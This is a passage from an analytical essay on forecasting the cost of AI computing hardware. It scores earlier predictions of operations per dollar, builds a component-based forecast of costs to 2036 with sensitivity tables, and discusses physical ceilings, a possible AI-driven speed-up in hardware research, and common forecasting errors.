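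It is early to score these forecasts. The period contains only one large jump, from the H100 to Blackwell, and part of that came from a lower markup. Barnett's 80% concerned the next half-century, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's deadline is 2043. If 16-bit operations per dollar kept growing at 31% a year, the price of chip speed would pass their mark for a tenfold reduction around 2032 and for a hundredfold reduction around 2040. However, they were forecasting total cost, including electricity.

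### Scoring the level

Cotra's 2020 report estimated that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025. In 2022 she raised this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for three reasons, which Hadshar quotes. The A100 performed two to three times as many operations per dollar as the V100, which she had used in her estimate. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed. Developers were also using about half of a chip's peak speed rather than a third. Multiplying the midpoints of these corrections gives 9.4, close to the 9.5-fold increase in her estimate.

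| Forecast or outcome | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Tournament median, for 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 rented at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, a third of peak | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same H100, half of peak | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Owner's cost in the worked example | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Best GPU on the market, extrapolated to 2025 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

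Hadshar compares the forecasts with the last figure in a follow-up post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. By that measure, both Cotra and the tournament's forecasters guessed too low, and Cotra's revised figure was closer. Judged by the price of renting an H100 in 2025, however, the tournament median looks right and Cotra's revised figure looks several times too high. The tournament's match with rental prices is partly luck, because its question asked about retail prices, and converting those into operations per dollar requires assuming how long a chip runs.

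Cotra's original forecast also compared differently with actual prices within a year, because rents for the same chip changed. In October 2025, a dollar of H100 time bought almost twice as many operations as she had predicted. A year later, at $2.74 an hour, a dollar bought about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, close to the 5.3 × 10¹⁷ on her curve for 2026.

The tournament's forecasters made an avoidable mistake. On one team, five of the eight started from an outdated Wikipedia table of GPU prices. As a result, many participants predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available in 2022.

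*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that her forecast of operations per dollar was close. Her large error was in the efficiency of algorithms. She expected it to grow about 30% a year, but it grew about 200%. Over five years that gap compounds to a factor of about 65, far more than any disagreement about hardware prices in the table.

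### What crowds can add

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 111 people predicted how many points on a graphics benchmark the best GPU would deliver per dollar (*What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*). Their median forecast of 63.9 was too optimistic, as the result was 40.8. The benchmark measures consumer graphics, so the miss is only weak evidence about AI chips, but the crowd put half of its probability between 61 and 68, a very narrow range given how far off it was.

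The site recorded the result of an older question, Anthony (2018), *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop of computing*, as ambiguous after its date had passed. Another question, about when a trillion FLOP/s will cost less than $1, is still open, and the median answer is May 2030. A B200 costs $13 to $18 per trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and $7 to $9 at 8 bits, so the answer could depend heavily on which number format counts.

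The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. On these, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend either. Simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, unlike the price of computation. The next answers, including those on computing prices in 2030, will not be available for several years.

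### A ceiling from physics

Forecasters can also start from a physical limit. *GATE* (2025), a model in which Epoch AI simulates how AI automation could affect the economy, includes a maximum for hardware efficiency. Its derivation begins with Ho and colleagues' limit on operations per joule and supposes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

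**5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar**

Spreading this over ten years of use gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. The starting value, based on an H100, is 10¹⁸, so hardware could improve 100,000-fold. Epoch AI allows a range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵ and notes that other bottlenecks could stop progress first.

The 100,000-fold figure is too high because the ceiling counts 4-bit operations and the starting value counts 16-bit ones. Under Ho and colleagues' assumption about number formats, using 16 bits for both lowers the ceiling 16-fold. Keeping electricity at 8 cents lowers it another eightfold. The ceiling is then about 1.4 × 10²¹, or 1,400 times the starting value, which is close to the limit on total cost that follows from electricity's present share of that cost.

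Even the lower ceiling has little effect on a forecast for 2036, because hardware would take more than 25 years to reach it at the initial growth rate in *GATE*, 27.5% a year.

### A forecast from density, manufacturing and margins

In the forum discussion between Nesov and Todd, another participant built a forecast from separate trends. By this person's estimate, 16-bit speed per area of silicon had been growing 35% a year, about 25% from denser transistors and 10% from better design. The participant expected 25% a year in total through 2045, provided that AI had not matched human abilities by then. Manufacturing would also get 5% cheaper a year, and Nvidia's shrinking margin would lower prices fourfold, once. Over 20 years this gives

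**1.25 × 1.05 × 4^(1/20) ≈ 1.4**

or growth of about 40% a year in operations per dollar.

Nesov objected that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. Removing it would cut the data centre's cost by a factor of 1.33 rather than four, and the result would drop to 33% a year.

A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes both denser transistors and a falling price per area of silicon, but wafer prices have risen about as fast as density. If that continues, only better design will lower the cost of silicon per operation, by about 10% a year.

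### A worked forecast for 2036

The worked example's 42 cents per 10¹⁸ operations can serve as the starting point for 2026. The chip accounts for 19 cents, of which 3.8 cents is fabrication and the rest is the seller's margin, including design cost. Servers, network and building cost another 19 cents. The building makes up about 4 of those, judging by the 2026 campus described earlier, where everything other than computing equipment is around a tenth of the yearly cost. The building is grouped with the 4 cents of electricity because both costs depend on energy per operation.

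The percentages below are yearly growth in operations per dollar spent on each part, except for the margin percentage, which is the margin's level in 2036. The number format (16 bits), utilisation, service life and electricity price stay constant.

| Part | Cost today | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 3.8 cents | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Seller's margin in 2036 | 15.2 cents (80%) | 80% | 60% | 40% |
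| Servers and network | 15 cents | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Electricity and building | 8 cents | 10% | 20% | 34% |

The middle rate for fabrication assumes that transistor costs stay flat and design keeps improving at its recent pace. The low rate assumes that more expensive memory cancels most of that improvement. The high rate would require transistors and memory to start getting cheaper again.

Nvidia keeps its 80% margin in the low case. The middle case uses 60%, the margin Broadcom earns on Google's chips. The high case uses 40%, which would still leave enough to pay for design.

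The rates for **servers and network** have the weakest support. The low rate is slightly above the recent 3% for general-purpose processors. The high rate is the growth in operations per dollar for complete Nvidia systems from the V100 to the H100, excluding the gain from skipping zeros. The middle rate is a guess between them.

**Electricity and building.** Energy efficiency improved 17% a year from the H100 to the B300 and 34% a year in leading AI supercomputers. The low rate allows for a further slowdown.

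Adding up the parts gives the cost of 10¹⁸ operations in 2036:

| | 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 19.0 cents | 14.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Servers and network | 15.0 cents | 9.2 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Electricity and building | 8.0 cents | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 42.0 cents | 26.4 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Fall in total cost | – | 1.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 15-fold |
| Growth in operations per dollar, per year | – | 5% | 17% | 31% |

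In the middle case, electricity's share falls from 10% to about 7%. The slowdown comes from hardware improving more slowly than before, not from electricity costs.

A straight extrapolation at 33% a year, the rate for GPUs from 2006 to 2021, gives a 17-fold fall, to 2.4 cents. At the 49% rate of 2023 to 2025, the fall would be 54-fold. Even the high case, in which everything goes well, gives a smaller fall than either.

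There are good reasons to expect slower progress than the straight extrapolation implies, since fabrication cost per operation has fallen slowly and the markup cannot keep shrinking. But a forecast built from parts includes only improvements that someone can name today. A forecaster using this method in 2016 would have had no reason to include tensor cores, and 16-bit operations per dollar rose 24-fold over the next nine years. The tournament results are another reason not to discard the trend.

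The middle case implies a 4.8-fold fall in cost per operation by 2036, and the 33% extrapolation implies a 17-fold fall. Weighting them equally, using the geometric mean, gives a fall of about ninefold, or 25% growth a year in operations per dollar. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs $42 million in the worked example, would then cost a little under $5 million. The equal weights are a judgement, and someone who expects a successor to tensor cores should give the extrapolation more weight.

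### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives these falls in total cost by 2036:

| Assumption | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | 3.0-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Fabrication | 3.5-fold | 6.4-fold |
| Seller's margin | 3.4-fold | 5.6-fold |
| Electricity and building | 4.0-fold | 5.4-fold |

The cost of servers and networks affects the result most, although people who forecast computing prices write mainly about chips. It is also the part with the least data, so price histories for switches, cables and server memory would improve the forecast more than another estimate of transistor density. A 46% rise in the price of electricity would add only 0.3 cents to the middle total.

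If the four errors were independent, the combined range would be about 2.4- to 7.7-fold. That range is too narrow because a faster processor lowers the cost per operation of everything around it, so the errors will tend to go in the same direction.

Number format could matter more than any of these assumptions. A B300 does 5.6 times as many 4-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can move all their work from 16-bit to 4-bit gains more at once than they would in ten years under the middle case. Forecasters should add this as a separate, one-time gain, only for work that can use it.

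### If AI speeds up hardware research

All of these rates assume that people keep doing most hardware research. One team in the tournament noted that applying advanced AI to the problem could lower prices dramatically and unpredictably. In 2025, *Takeoff speeds update* described AI systems as already useful in software development and AI research. Much of chip design is also writing and testing code. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress quickly, because well-known laws of semiconductor physics limit energy efficiency.

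The research equation in *GATE* gives a rough idea of the possible size of the effect:

**growth rate of hardware efficiency ∝ (research spending)^0.14 × (efficiency already reached)^(−0.077)**

Ten times the spending raises the growth rate only 1.4-fold. The increase is so small partly because Epoch AI assumes that extra money buys much less than proportionally more research work. AI could supply that work directly. Epoch AI uses an exponent of 0.4 for research work itself, so ten times as much work would make progress 2.5 times as fast. That exponent comes from the development of Stockfish, a chess program, so it is weak evidence about chips.

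Suppose AI multiplies hardware research tenfold in 2028, and the three growth rates in the middle case then become 2.5 times as high (on a logarithmic scale). The result depends on how long the improvements take to reach buyers.

| Delay after 2028 | Fall in total cost by 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 21-fold |
| 3 years | 12-fold |
| 6 years | 7-fold |
| No speed-up | 4.8-fold |

Some delay is unavoidable because companies need time to design chips, correct them and build new cleanrooms. Better designs could plausibly reach buyers after three years and cheaper fabrication after six, for a total fall of just under tenfold. Much more capable AI would also increase demand for chips. If scarcity kept the seller's margin at 80%, the 12-fold fall with a three-year delay would shrink to eightfold.

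Physical limits might also slow progress. With a three-year delay, energy efficiency improves 24-fold by 2036, which would be nearly all the improvement still possible at 16 bits if the true ceiling is a fifth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The calculation leaves out the last term of the equation, which slows growth by 16% for each tenfold gain already made.

By these numbers, AI-driven research could roughly double the middle case's gain by 2036, and it would matter much more in the following decade.

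### Common errors and how to spot them

A switch to shorter number formats can look like a lasting trend. If it has inflated the growth rate, the rate will be lower when speeds are compared in a single format. From early 2023 to late 2025, performance per dollar grew 40% a year by Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure but 31% a year at 16 bits. Over ten years, the first rate would produce a 29-fold gain and the second a 14-fold gain.

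A rise in the price of an unchanged chip is a sign of scarcity pricing. In November 2026 a B200 rented for about six times what the chip in the worked example costs its owner per hour, and Epoch AI said demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. A forecaster who used that rent as the 2026 cost would set the starting point far too high, and would later mistake the fall in rents as the shortage ended for technical progress.

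Historical chip prices already include every past change in markup, so extrapolating them and then subtracting a future fall in Nvidia's margin may count the same kind of gain twice. One check is to divide the forecast price by the forecast fabrication cost. If the ratio drops below about 1.3, the seller can no longer recover the cost of design. A related mistake is to apply a fall in the chip's price to the whole system. In the worked example, halving the chip's price lowers the total cost by only 23%.

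Holding energy per operation fixed makes electricity's share of the cost climb steeply in the forecast, although that share has been roughly stable in the data. In the middle case, electricity and the building would stay at 8 cents and make up more than half of the total in 2036, and the total would fall 2.7-fold instead of 4.8-fold. Letting energy per operation fall forever is also a mistake, because a long enough forecast would then require more operations per joule than the physical ceiling allows.
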